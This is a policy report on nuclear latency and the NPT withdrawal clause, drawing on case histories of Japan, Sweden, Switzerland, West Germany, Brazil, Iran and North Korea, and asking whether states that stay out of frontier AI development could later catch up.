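# Nuclear latency as a way back from renunciation, and whether states that fall behind in frontier AI have one

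## What nuclear latency is, and what it would mean to fall behind in AI

A state has nuclear latency if it has the technical ability to make nuclear weapons but has not made them. Many states that renounced the bomb kept this ability, because the plants that make or recycle fuel for power reactors can also make the material for a weapon. Japan, the usual example, has pledged under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons. But since the 1970s it has been able to reprocess spent reactor fuel, which yields plutonium. Levite and Dalton (2026) judge in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that Japan could probably develop weapons within months.

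A state that decides today not to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, may have good universities, plenty of electricity and a few data centres. But the frontier will have moved by the time it changes its mind, and it is not obvious what it could keep in the meantime that would serve the same purpose as Japan's reprocessing technology. It might still be able to re-enter after a delay, or the leaders' advantage might grow until staying out becomes permanent. Whether a state can re-enter is a separate question from whether nuclear weapons or AI are worth having.

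### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Writers on proliferation often use related terms interchangeably. Levite and Dalton, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, try to distinguish them. They define nuclear hedging as a strategy in which a government develops what it needs to build nuclear weapons but chooses, for the time being, not to build them. The idea goes back to Levite's *Never Say Never Again*, an article from the winter of 2002–03, which placed hedging between pursuing weapons and abandoning a weapons programme.

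A threshold state has taken hedging about as far as it can go. Levite and Dalton define it as a state that could produce its first nuclear explosive device roughly three to six months after deciding to do so. They consider a state past the threshold if it has made the nuclear core and the other components but left them unassembled, since it needs only hours or days to finish.

Scholars disagree about what "latency" means. Levite and Dalton reserve the word for capability that builds up as a by-product of peaceful or other military programmes, with no plan for a nuclear weapon. Others do not make intent part of the definition. The Australian safeguards expert John Carlson, in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, a paper he updated after the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, allows that latency may be inadvertent or deliberate. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear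 Proliferation*, defines it by how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count any state with a working enrichment or reprocessing capability as latent.

This report uses "latency" in the wider sense, to mean the capability to build nuclear weapons, whatever the government intends. Intent is a poor basis for a definition because it is hard to judge from a state's activity. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argued that analysts had repeatedly credited states with weapons ambitions they barely had, because activity that looks like a bomb programme can have other motives. Intentions also change with governments, and a later government that wants to reverse a renunciation will inherit the existing facilities.

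On the technical test, latency is fairly common. Whitlark and Mehta found 32 states that had it at one time or another, including the ten that went on to acquire weapons. Only five of the 32 never had a weapons programme. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, speaking at UCLA in December 2024, put the number at 33. Lodgaard, reviewing Fuhrmann's book on the subject, divides them into thirteen countries that could produce fissile material only in laboratory gram quantities, ten that could make enough for at least one bomb, and ten that became armed. A "latent" state may therefore have only a few grams of fissile material in a laboratory, or it may be a few months from building a device.

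### Why enrichment and reprocessing are the bottleneck

A nuclear weapon needs a core of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent or more. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a working reactor, and reprocessing then separates it chemically from the spent fuel.

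Both technologies serve power stations as well as bombs. Carlson points out that no inherent technical barrier stops an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel from making weapons material, and that centrifuge plants are especially easy to adapt. Weapon-grade plutonium is at least 93 percent plutonium-239, whereas the plutonium in ordinary spent power-reactor fuel is around 55 percent, so a state that wants the option will favour reactors from which it can remove fuel early. Still, Carlson thinks a small plutonium extraction plant would be much easier to build from scratch than an enrichment plant. Carlson (2021), writing later in *Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, still described the difficulty of developing these capabilities as a major obstacle to proliferation.

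Sagan describes studies that measured general industrial capacity instead. One influential data set from 1984 scored states on ten indicators, including steel output, nitric acid production and the manufacture of cars, radios and televisions, which stood in for expertise in explosives and electronics. By that measure, 34 states could build a bomb in 1982. An update that assumed any state could buy uranium put the figure at 48 for 1992. A 2007 study refined this approach and rated Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea for 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. General industrial capacity was a bad guide to which states could build a weapon because it left out the one input that was hard to obtain.

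That input has become easier to obtain. Levite and Dalton think that the spread of centrifuge technology has greatly lowered the technical and economic barriers, and that states can now hide enrichment plants far better than the NPT's negotiators imagined.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, quantifies the bottleneck using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses.

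The significant quantity is a planning figure for inspectors, and it is partly political. A bomb can be made with less material, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore calls chronically short.

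### What breakout time measures and what it leaves out

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to build a weapon, to have enough weapon-grade material for one device. It depends on the state's enrichment capacity and its starting stock of material. After the 2015 deal, Iran spoke of eventually expanding its enrichment capacity to 200 times the permitted level, which Carlson estimated would cut its breakout time from twelve months to as little as two days. According to a commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, RSIS (2026), breakout times would also be much shorter if more countries produced and stored HALEU, a reactor fuel enriched to just under 20 percent.

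The measure ends once the material exists, but the state must still turn it into metal parts. The IAEA estimates that this takes seven to ten days starting from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure oxides, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium, including enrichment. These estimates are generous because they assume that every facility already exists, that the state has rehearsed the processes with substitute materials, and that it has built and tested the non-nuclear components. They also leave out transport and final assembly. By these estimates, starting from separated plutonium rather than spent fuel saves only a couple of months, but a state without a reprocessing plant would have to build one before it could use spent fuel.

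Levite and Dalton write that, besides fissile material, a usable arsenal requires a warhead design, a missile or aircraft to carry the warhead, military units trained to handle it, and a political strategy for the dangerous period before the arsenal is ready. They think fissile material is the standard measure mainly because outsiders can observe and count it.

Estimates of breakout time also assume that the state moves quickly and openly. The Washington Institute distinguishes this from "sneak-out", production at an undeclared plant, and "creep-out", a slow build-up at inspected facilities that prepares for either of the other routes. Levite and Dalton presume that sneaking out would take longer, but they doubt that anyone could confidently estimate how much longer while it was happening. Technical estimates also assume that the government can carry out its plan. Sagan faults the technical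 studies for ignoring the domestic politics and bureaucratic competence this depends on.

### The terms on which states renounced the bomb

Four articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in UNODA's text, matter for a state's way back from renunciation. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

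Under Article II, these states agree not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspection) on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of relevant equipment, materials and information.

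Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of those events. The parties kept this right when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

The treaty's negotiators left the boundary between permitted and forbidden work vague. Levite and Dalton observe that the treaty does not define "manufacture", and Carlson notes that it does not define "peaceful purposes" either. Iran has long maintained that Article IV entitles it to enrich uranium. In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, the former US official Ford (2024) rejects that reading as mischievous and wants governments to repudiate it. Whitlark and Mehta treat acquiring latency as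 legal under the treaty.

According to Levite and Dalton, the vagueness was intended to win over governments that might have wanted nuclear weapons and would renounce them only if they could keep an option for an emergency. That option required both a right to leave the treaty and the freedom to use material gathered for peaceful purposes in weapons afterwards. The negotiators understood this at the time. States that renounced nuclear weapons therefore kept a legal way back to them, and those with the right plants also had a physical one.

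### Staying out of frontier AI

No treaty of this kind exists for AI. A state abstains by not building, and it can start building whenever it likes without giving notice or expelling inspectors. This freedom is of limited use because nothing comparable to Article IV obliges the leading states to share chips, data or know-how with those that hold back. A late entrant, meaning a state that stayed out of frontier AI development and later decides to build, therefore has no claim on anyone's help. A state that abstains from development can still use AI heavily, running its hospitals and ministries on foreign models without being able to make one itself.

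Which models count as *frontier AI* depends on the date, since a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary soon afterwards.

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run models. Training passes enormous amounts of data through a model to adjust its parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour. Training a frontier model occupies large clusters of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material because it is physical, costly and at least partly countable, but no fixed amount of it will always be enough to train a frontier model.

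An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so others can run and adapt it on their own machines. The developer cannot take it back. A state that downloads one gets a finished product almost free, but it may not get the data, code or experience that went into the model, which it would need to make the next one.

*Distillation* is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer collects the stronger model's answers to many questions and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones, which can transfer much of the ability for far less than the original cost. It requires access to the stronger model, and it works better for getting close to a leader than for overtaking one.

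*Recursive self-improvement* is when AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, for example by writing the code and running the experiments. If the effect is strong, whoever has the best models also improves fastest, so their lead could widen. Owning a nuclear weapon does not similarly make the next one easier to invent.

### Two meanings of catching up

A state can catch up by reaching a fixed level of capability or by regaining its position relative to the leader. In AI, a state can reach that fixed level and still be far behind the leader.

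Nuclear latency is mostly about the first. A simple fission bomb still works as a weapon, however advanced other countries' arsenals have become. Ford argues that states can rebuild what they once built from scratch, and more easily the second time because everyone knows it is possible. Moore quotes the physicist Ed Lyman's observation that the IAEA still bases its inspection goals on the uranium figures in its first safeguards glossary, from 1980, so the figure would still be 25 kilograms for a state that had paused for forty years.

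Relative position matters somewhat even with nuclear weapons. Ford remarks that when the two superpowers held more than 60,000 weapons between them, a newcomer's first few might have amounted to a rounding error. But a late entrant does not have to match the largest arsenal before other states must take its weapons into account.

In AI, a state may want either kind of catching up. A health ministry that needs a model good enough to transcribe consultations has a fixed target, and later progress elsewhere does not make its task harder. A cyber-defence agency whose opponents attack with the newest models has a target that moves as those models improve, so it cares about the lag, the number of months after the leader that a follower reaches the same capability.

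As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader's capability doubles every twelve months on some agreed scale, and a late entrant runs twelve months behind. The late entrant reaches each level a year after the leader, so at any given moment it has half the leader's capability. If both then speed up to a doubling every six months and the lag stays at twelve months, the late entrant has a quarter. It has fallen further behind in relative capability, even though it is advancing faster than before and its lag in time hasn't changed.

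Evidence that a state can reach a given level of capability is thus not always evidence that it can close the gap with the leaders. An open-weight model may give a late entrant last year's capability for the cost of running it, which would be enough for a health ministry but would leave a cyber-defence agency a year behind.

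## The case that nuclear renunciation could be undone

Governments found it easier to renounce nuclear weapons because the renunciation did not have to be final. They had the right to leave the NPT. According to Levite and Dalton, states without nuclear weapons also let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material on the understanding that they would remain free to make and store large quantities of weapon-usable material. A government could therefore lawfully build up the scarcest ingredient of a bomb under inspection and decide later what to do with it.

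According to Levite and Dalton, this bargain assumed that fissile material would be hard to make and even harder to hide, that states without weapons would mostly not stockpile it under a pretext, and that only the established nuclear powers would remove material from inspection for other military uses, such as submarine fuel. These assumptions held well enough for several decades. Dozens of governments joined, and many that had once considered weapons lost interest, partly because security guarantees from the major powers became more valuable to them.

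### What governments asked for before they signed

Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, trace the exit clause to a proposal by US negotiators, who said the Senate would not ratify a treaty without one. The Soviet negotiators thought the clause unnecessary because, in their view, a sovereign state could leave any treaty. They also feared that lawyers might treat a stated way out as the only one. The final wording accommodates both sides by opening with each party's national sovereignty and then setting conditions for withdrawal.

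The drafters copied most of the withdrawal clause from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground and under water. They added that a departing state must also notify the UN Security Council and explain which events compelled it to leave. Brazil objected to the first requirement and Romania to the second. Mohamed Shaker, whose history of the negotiations Nielsen and Simpson rely on, thought the additions discouraged hasty withdrawal while preserving the basic right to withdraw.

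A state leaving the treaty decides for itself whether "extraordinary events" have occurred. Egypt wanted to limit the grounds for leaving to breaches of the treaty and transfers of weapons. Nigeria wanted broader grounds that would let a state leave if others' refusal to join upset the balance of power in its region. The superpowers preferred to leave the phrase undefined. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, mentioned the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds. This suited West Germany and Italy, which depended on NATO for protection and wanted to be free to reconsider if it broke up.

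They also wanted the treaty to expire. Washington and Moscow had proposed an unlimited term, but according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, it was eventually limited to 25 years because Italy, West Germany and other Western Europeans insisted. Declassified US papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that in January 1968 an informant in the West German government told American diplomats about a meeting between Chancellor Kiesinger and his defence advisers. Kiesinger had sought a much shorter term and still thought the treaty restricted his country too much, although he did not want to block it. Other West German officials feared that the NPT might outlast the North Atlantic Treaty, leaving West Germany without an American guarantee and unable to build its own deterrent in time.

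*The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a background paper American officials wrote in 1967 for a trip to Konrad Adenauer's funeral, traced all of Bonn's objections to the treaty to a "reluctance to relinquish for all time" its access to nuclear arms while Moscow still opposed German reunification.

 

West German diplomats spent a year and a half trying to change the provisions of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and their official interpretations, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, but senior officials still could not agree on whether to join. Willy Brandt's government signed the treaty in November 1969.

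Other allies had similar doubts. Amintore Fanfani, Italy's foreign minister, proposed a renunciation that would lapse if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament. Some influential Italians told American analysts that renouncing nuclear weapons forever would leave Italy with permanent second-class status. Italy did not ratify the treaty until 1975. Japan supported the treaty at the United Nations but would not co-sponsor the resolution. Its ambassador in Washington said some Japanese thought it imprudent to sign while China had the bomb. Japan signed early in 1970 and took six more years to ratify. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, objected to "giving up the nuclear option for a period as long as twenty-five years" when nobody could foresee the region's future.

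Some objections concerned technology more than weapons. A Brazilian ambassador complained that the treaty would put his country under a 25-year technological freeze, and Australian officials worried that their nuclear industry would get stuck at a primitive stage. Both feared that abstaining would leave their countries steadily further behind. Article IV's promise of peaceful nuclear cooperation was meant to address that fear.

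The US government knew that the treaty left states a route to the bomb. In May 1968 the political scientist Richard Rosecrance warned in a study for State Department planners that states could lawfully reach "nuclear pregnancy", where their peaceful programmes were a short step from a bomb, and then leave the treaty. He thought Washington had little leverage to stop them, and that its best protection was to keep its forces and political commitments abroad.

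Most of these papers are American, so they give the German and Japanese positions second-hand, and they describe no plan by either country to build a bomb. But they agree that allied governments saw a permanent promise as a burden and bargained to reduce it. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) judges that the negotiators made withdrawal relatively easy. Shaker expected withdrawal to be highly controversial, because a state that left would probably have to realign its whole foreign policy. Both can be right, because the first judgement is about the legal procedure and the second is about the political consequences.

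### Hedging as a deliberate policy

Levite's *Never Say Never Again* is the standard account of how governments use such an option. He wanted to explain why so many weapons programmes had stopped short, and he found that a government that halts one often keeps part of it. He defines hedging as maintaining, or only appearing to maintain, a workable option to build nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years. The appearance matters because a hedge can influence allies and rivals even if nobody has tested whether it would work. Levite considered Japan the most prominent example of hedging.

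In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Vipin Narang divided hedging into three kinds. A technical hedger has many of the ingredients for a weapon, usually from a civil programme, but has made no explicit decision to keep a weapons option. An insurance hedger deliberately shortens the time it would need to build a weapon, in case an ally abandons it or a rival arms itself. A hard hedger has gone much further towards a weapon and has powerful supporters of one at home, but its leaders hold back from the final decision. Narang treats Japan and West Germany as insurance hedgers, and Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers.

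The kind of hedge affects what would lead a state to reverse its renunciation. An insurance hedger's restraint depends on conditions abroad, especially on its ally. A hard hedger's restraint depends more on domestic politics, so an election or a change of party leader could be enough to end it.

### Japan

Japan has kept both enrichment and reprocessing, with American consent since 1988. Washington has not given South Korea the same permission. Japan has also separated far more plutonium than its reactors have used, and its government reports a stock of roughly 44 tonnes. Less than nine tonnes of this is in Japan, and the rest is in Britain and France, whose plants reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract. Carlson (2021), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and Horizontal Proliferation in the Asia-Pacific Region*, calculates from the IAEA's significant quantity that one tonne would be enough for well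 over 100 weapons. By the same arithmetic, the plutonium in Japan would be enough for about a thousand. That plutonium is under IAEA inspection, and most of it comes from power-reactor fuel and so is not the grade a weapons programme would choose.

The clearest evidence of intent is an internal outline of foreign policy that a planning committee in Japan's Foreign Ministry wrote in September 1969. The committee recommended that Japan not possess nuclear weapons for the time being, whether or not it joined the NPT, but that it always keep the economic and technical potential to make them and make sure others did not restrict that potential. The ministry released the paper in 2010.

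This was a planning document, not a cabinet decision. Scholars studying the question for the cabinet's intelligence office in the same period concluded that an arsenal would isolate Japan diplomatically without making it safer. The two documents are compatible, because if weapons were a bad idea in 1969 but might not always be, it made sense to keep the potential to build them, especially when the electricity industry would pay for much of it.

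Some Japanese politicians have since made the argument openly. Carlson cites remarks that Satoshi Morimoto made before he became defence minister as an example of the view that Japan should keep its fuel-cycle capabilities to preserve a weapons option. Carlson rejects the common description of Japan as a screwdriver's turn from the bomb, because it ignores the work Japan would still have to do on warheads and delivery, and the strength of its commitment against nuclear weapons.

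### Sweden and Switzerland

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020) lists Sweden and Switzerland among the states that observers in the 1960s thought technically able to build nuclear weapons within ten years. Both were neutral, so neither had an ally's nuclear guarantee.

Swedish commanders wanted nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but public opinion leaned against them. The governing Social Democrats were divided and settled on a policy of "freedom of action". Defence scientists could study nuclear weapons to protect Sweden against them, the civil programme would build reactors that could also yield plutonium, and the government would decide later whether to build weapons. In papers the Wilson Center has published, State Department analysts expected the government to "delay a decision as long as possible".

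Sweden benefited from the delay. Levite and Dalton write that during these years it obtained American help with civil nuclear energy and a tacit commitment to protect it under the US nuclear umbrella. It signed the NPT in 1968 and then gave up most of what it had kept. The defence research institute wound down its plutonium work in the early 1970s, and in 2012 Sweden sent its last few kilograms of separated plutonium to the United States. Sweden had valued the option mainly before it renounced weapons, as a way to postpone the choice and bargain over it.

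Switzerland kept the option open for longer, but with less capability. In 1958 its government declared that the army should have nuclear weapons if the country's defence required them, and in 1962 voters rejected a constitutional ban. Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1977. A government committee on nuclear-weapon questions lasted until 1988, which is unusually direct evidence that officials kept the subject open after renouncing weapons. But the country had no enrichment industry, and its reserve consisted of a few tonnes of unenriched uranium and about 20 kilograms of plutonium from a research reactor, or two and a half of the IAEA's significant quantities. Building weapons would therefore have been slow and would have produced only a small arsenal.

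### West Germany and Brazil

West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. In March 1970, just over three months after signing the NPT, it concluded the Treaty of Almelo with Britain and the Netherlands. The three countries agreed to enrich uranium together using centrifuges, and their joint company became Urenco. The agreement gave West Germany a share in centrifuge technology. According to Carlson, British officials had warned their American counterparts during the NPT negotiations that centrifuges posed a serious risk to the NPT's aims, but the negotiators left the text as it was.

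Urenco is weak evidence of a hedge. The partners said they wanted to supply fuel for power stations and depend less on the United States, and joint ownership meant that no government could redirect the work without the others noticing. Bonn's diplomacy is better evidence. Whitlark and Mehta write that West Germany used its latent capacity to bargain hard with Washington over what it would get for forgoing weapons. Germany still enriches uranium, but its legal way back has narrowed because it repeated its renunciation in the 1990 treaty on the terms of reunification, which has no withdrawal clause. The foreword to a lecture by the historian Krieger links the durability of this renunciation to the American promise of nuclear protection, which is the condition an insurance hedger would set.

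Brazil kept the option of building nuclear weapons by staying out of the NPT until 1998. In 1968 its diplomats insisted on the right to make "peaceful nuclear explosives", devices for civil engineering that use the same technology as bombs. In the 1970s it arranged to buy enrichment and reprocessing plants from West Germany, although Carlson writes that international concern stopped such transfers. The armed forces then ran their own secret enrichment programme. Brazil also prepared two shafts for nuclear tests but never used them, and it sealed the site in 1990.

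Brazil did not give up enrichment. Its navy runs a plant intended to make fuel for power stations and for a nuclear-powered submarine. Brazil's safeguards agreement allows it to withdraw submarine fuel from normal inspection, on terms it has yet to settle with the IAEA. Brazil's intentions in the 1980s are easier to establish than West Germany's, because Brazil had a test shaft, which a power programme does not need. Since then the navy's stated purpose has been propulsion, but the plant would still be useful to a future government that wanted nuclear weapons.

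### Rockets as a separate part of the hedge

A state also needs a way to deliver a weapon, and it can keep much of that ability without touching nuclear material. Carlson notes that aircraft are vulnerable to interception, so states prefer ballistic missiles. He treats a missile programme as a warning sign because these missiles are expensive and not very accurate, so they make most sense with highly destructive warheads. The usual threshold comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports and pay special attention to any missile that can carry 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. A state can still present a rocket above that threshold as part of a space programme.

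The NPT does not restrict rockets, and Levite and Dalton point out that no international institution has a formal mandate to monitor delivery systems the way the IAEA monitors nuclear material. Rocketry is therefore the easier part of a hedge to maintain openly. Japan launched its first satellite on a solid-fuel rocket in February 1970, eight days after it signed the NPT, and has since developed larger ones. Solid fuel matters because crews can store a rocket already fueled and launch it at short notice, as armies do with missiles.

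To turn a satellite launcher into a weapon, engineers would still have to develop a warhead that survives re-entry and guidance that brings it down on a target, and the armed forces would need protected launch sites. Japan's space programme has its own scientific purposes, but it has also preserved experience that would shorten this work.

The other four states had different means of delivering a weapon. West German forces already operated nuclear-capable delivery systems under NATO arrangements and trained to use them, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. West Germany was therefore much closer to having the delivery systems for a usable force than the fissile material. Sweden and Switzerland could have adapted combat aircraft that they needed anyway. Brazil's air force worked on a solid-fuel satellite launcher that never reached orbit.

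Levite and Dalton observe that, of two states approaching the threshold, one may be ahead in fissile material and the other in missiles. Breakout time measures only progress on the material, so it can overstate how close the first state is to a usable weapon and understate how close the second is.

### How many states kept the option, and whether energy explains it

The five cases belong to a larger group. Whitlark and Mehta count 32 latent states, using working enrichment or reprocessing as the only criterion. Ten of them obtained weapons, and 17 others had a weapons programme at some point without obtaining any. The other five, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain, had only energy programmes. So 17 of the 27 latent states that ever tried for a bomb stopped short of one despite having at least some of the necessary technology.

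The count covers the whole nuclear age, and many states have since given up the capability. In 2021 Carlson counted at least six states without nuclear weapons that were operating enrichment plants: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. Only Japan also had a reprocessing capability. Italy, Belgium, Australia and South Africa had given up earlier work, some of it on a small scale.

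One objection is that a country may build these plants because it wants electricity. Japan imports most of its energy, and in the 1970s many governments expected uranium to run short, which made recycling plutonium look prudent. Levite himself has warned that analysts often saw weapons ambitions where there were few or none. On this view, outsiders mistake ordinary industrial policy for a hedge.

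Whitlark and Mehta tested this statistically across all the latent states. They found that alliances, enduring rivalries and economic capacity were associated with acquiring latency, whereas energy consumption and concerns about access to energy markets generally were not. This counts against energy as the general explanation, but it cannot settle a particular case, and Japan could have had both motives. The documents are a better guide to individual countries. Their evidence of hedging is explicit for Japan and Switzerland, fairly clear for Sweden before 1968, and mostly indirect for West Germany.

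The objection is also weaker against the claim that renunciation could be undone than against claims about why states signed, because a later government inherits the plants whatever they were built for. Carlson adds that the capability itself could influence that government's motives, since a bomb is more tempting when most of the work is done.

### A target that stood still

The option kept its value because a simple bomb does not go out of date. South Africa acquired a handful of weapons decades after the first American ones, and North Korea's neighbours took its first test seriously in 2006. A state that waited thirty years faced more powerful potential enemies, but building a bomb took no more technical work than before.

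Weapons material also lasts. The main isotope in weapon-grade plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and Switzerland still had to guard the 20 kilograms it had acquired by the 1970s when it shipped them to the United States in 2016. Expertise is easier to lose, because people retire and forget, but a working civil plant trains their successors. Japan's fuel-cycle companies and Brazil's naval programme have kept employing people with relevant skills, whether or not anyone in government was thinking about weapons. The freeze that Brazil's ambassador feared in 1968 might have harmed his country's industry, but it would not have left Brazil unable to build a bomb.

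Because the target is fixed, analysts can compare breakout times from different years. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, US officials estimated that Iran would need two to three months to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one device. The deal was designed to lengthen this to at least a year by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then expanded both. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about twelve months to about twelve days. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, put it at one or two weeks.

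These figures all measure how far Iran was from having the same quantity of material, so the thirtyfold drop between 2018 and 2023 came entirely from changes in what Iran had. Whitlark and Mehta had noted that the deal left Iran a latent state because it kept its enrichment technology. Iran had accepted limits and given up most of its enriched uranium, but less than five years after the American withdrawal it was closer to having the material for a bomb than it had been before signing the deal.

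## How dependable the nuclear way back has been

Iran was estimated to be about twelve days from having enough material for a bomb, but it never tested that estimate. As far as outsiders knew, it still had no weapon when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. Iran had been technically close to a bomb for years, but that did not mean it could get one.

Very few states that renounced nuclear weapons have tried to go all the way back. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and South Africa dismantled its weapons before it joined. North Korea is the only state that renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty and then built them. South Korea and Taiwan started working towards a nuclear weapons option but stopped under American pressure.

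### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The treaty allows about eighteen months for this step, and North Korea took more than six years. Until 1992 the agency could inspect only two research facilities, under an agreement from 1977. Meanwhile North Korea started up a new reactor at Yongbyon and built a plant to separate plutonium from its fuel.

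When full inspections began, they revealed discrepancies suggesting that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, as the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung recounts. In February 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. The IAEA's board declared it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April, according to SIPRI's *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation*. By then North Korea had given notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, just before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

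Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea was to shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant and stop building two larger reactors. In return, according to the US research institute IEER, the United States promised two power reactors of a type less useful for weapons, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until they were ready. The existing reactor, fuel factory and reprocessing plant were frozen but stayed in place under IAEA monitoring, and spent fuel that still contained plutonium was stored nearby. So for eight years North Korea had an inspected reserve capability much like the one the treaty's bargain had envisaged.

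North Korea used that reserve quickly. Late in 2002 American officials confronted it with evidence of a secret enrichment programme, and the deal collapsed. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* gives the sequence. Between 22 and 24 December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and disrupted its surveillance equipment. On 27 December it ordered the inspectors out, and on 10 January 2003, nineteen days after cutting the first seal, it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

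North Korea also tried to shorten the notice period. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, explain that the drafters wanted three months' notice so that the Security Council could deal with a withdrawal that threatened peace. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, which would have left the Council a single day. Others disagreed. Du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*, counted a fresh three months and dated the exit to 10 April. On that reading North Korea was still bound by its obligations until then, and Rich Carlson (2003), in *The crisis in North Korea*, notes that the IAEA's board relied on this when it reported the country to the Security Council on 12 February.

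The Council did nothing for more than three years. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford blames China, which worked to prevent any action until North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions after that test and another in 2009 (International Peace Institute, *North Korea and the NPT*, 2010), and it kept tightening them until 2017. By then North Korea had tested intercontinental missiles.

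*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, a case study of North Korea up to 2003, argues that the treaty system worked in one important respect, by exposing the violations and giving other governments credible evidence to act on. Its designers had intended this, since they gave the IAEA no power to enforce compliance. This is a fair defence of the inspectors, but a government planning its own way back would mostly want to know what happens after detection. North Korea had nearly four years between announcing its exit from the treaty and testing a bomb.

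North Korea could survive being caught during that time because it had China's diplomatic cover and already had a non-nuclear deterrent. Ford observes that its conventional forces, together with the chemical and biological threat to Seoul, had been enough to deter an American invasion for decades. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994 but chose to negotiate, partly because a war in Korea would have been so destructive.

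North Korea is also an awkward precedent for a state that has kept to the treaty and then changes its mind. It had broken its safeguards agreement before it first gave notice, and it withdrew after being caught a second time. No compliant state has ever invoked Article X, so nobody knows how other governments would treat one that did. A country with good relations and a real emergency could fare quite differently, but it could also fare worse if it lacked North Korea's means of defending itself.

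### Governments did not agree on a penalty for leaving

After 2003 several governments proposed ways to make withdrawal less attractive. In 2008 the United States and South Korea called on all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that left the NPT, and to make it give up or return nuclear material it had acquired as a member. France wanted violators to remain accountable after they left. Germany wanted states that left to use whatever they had obtained as members only for peaceful purposes. Ford concludes that the world's response to the risk of further withdrawals has been "all but nonexistent". The one exception he finds is a nonbinding Security Council resolution of 2009, which encouraged suppliers to secure the return of their exports and urged them to require permanent safeguards.

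In 2020, Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, made the most developed proposal. He accepted that the right to withdraw could not be denied, but he wanted the Security Council to pass a binding resolution in advance declaring any notice of withdrawal a threat to international peace, which would clear the way for compulsory measures. A state that left would have to keep its enrichment and reprocessing plants under safeguards permanently, and it could not make weapons from material it had gathered under inspection. In a narrower version, a notice would count as a threat only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation.

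Under Goldschmidt's scheme, a state could still have left the treaty, but its existing plants would have stayed under permanent safeguards, so it would have had to build new ones to make weapons.

Ford thinks Russia and China resist such measures because they can tolerate proliferation when it mainly troubles the United States and its allies. Many non-aligned states object because they regard the treaty as unequal and do not want to make it harder to leave while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals.

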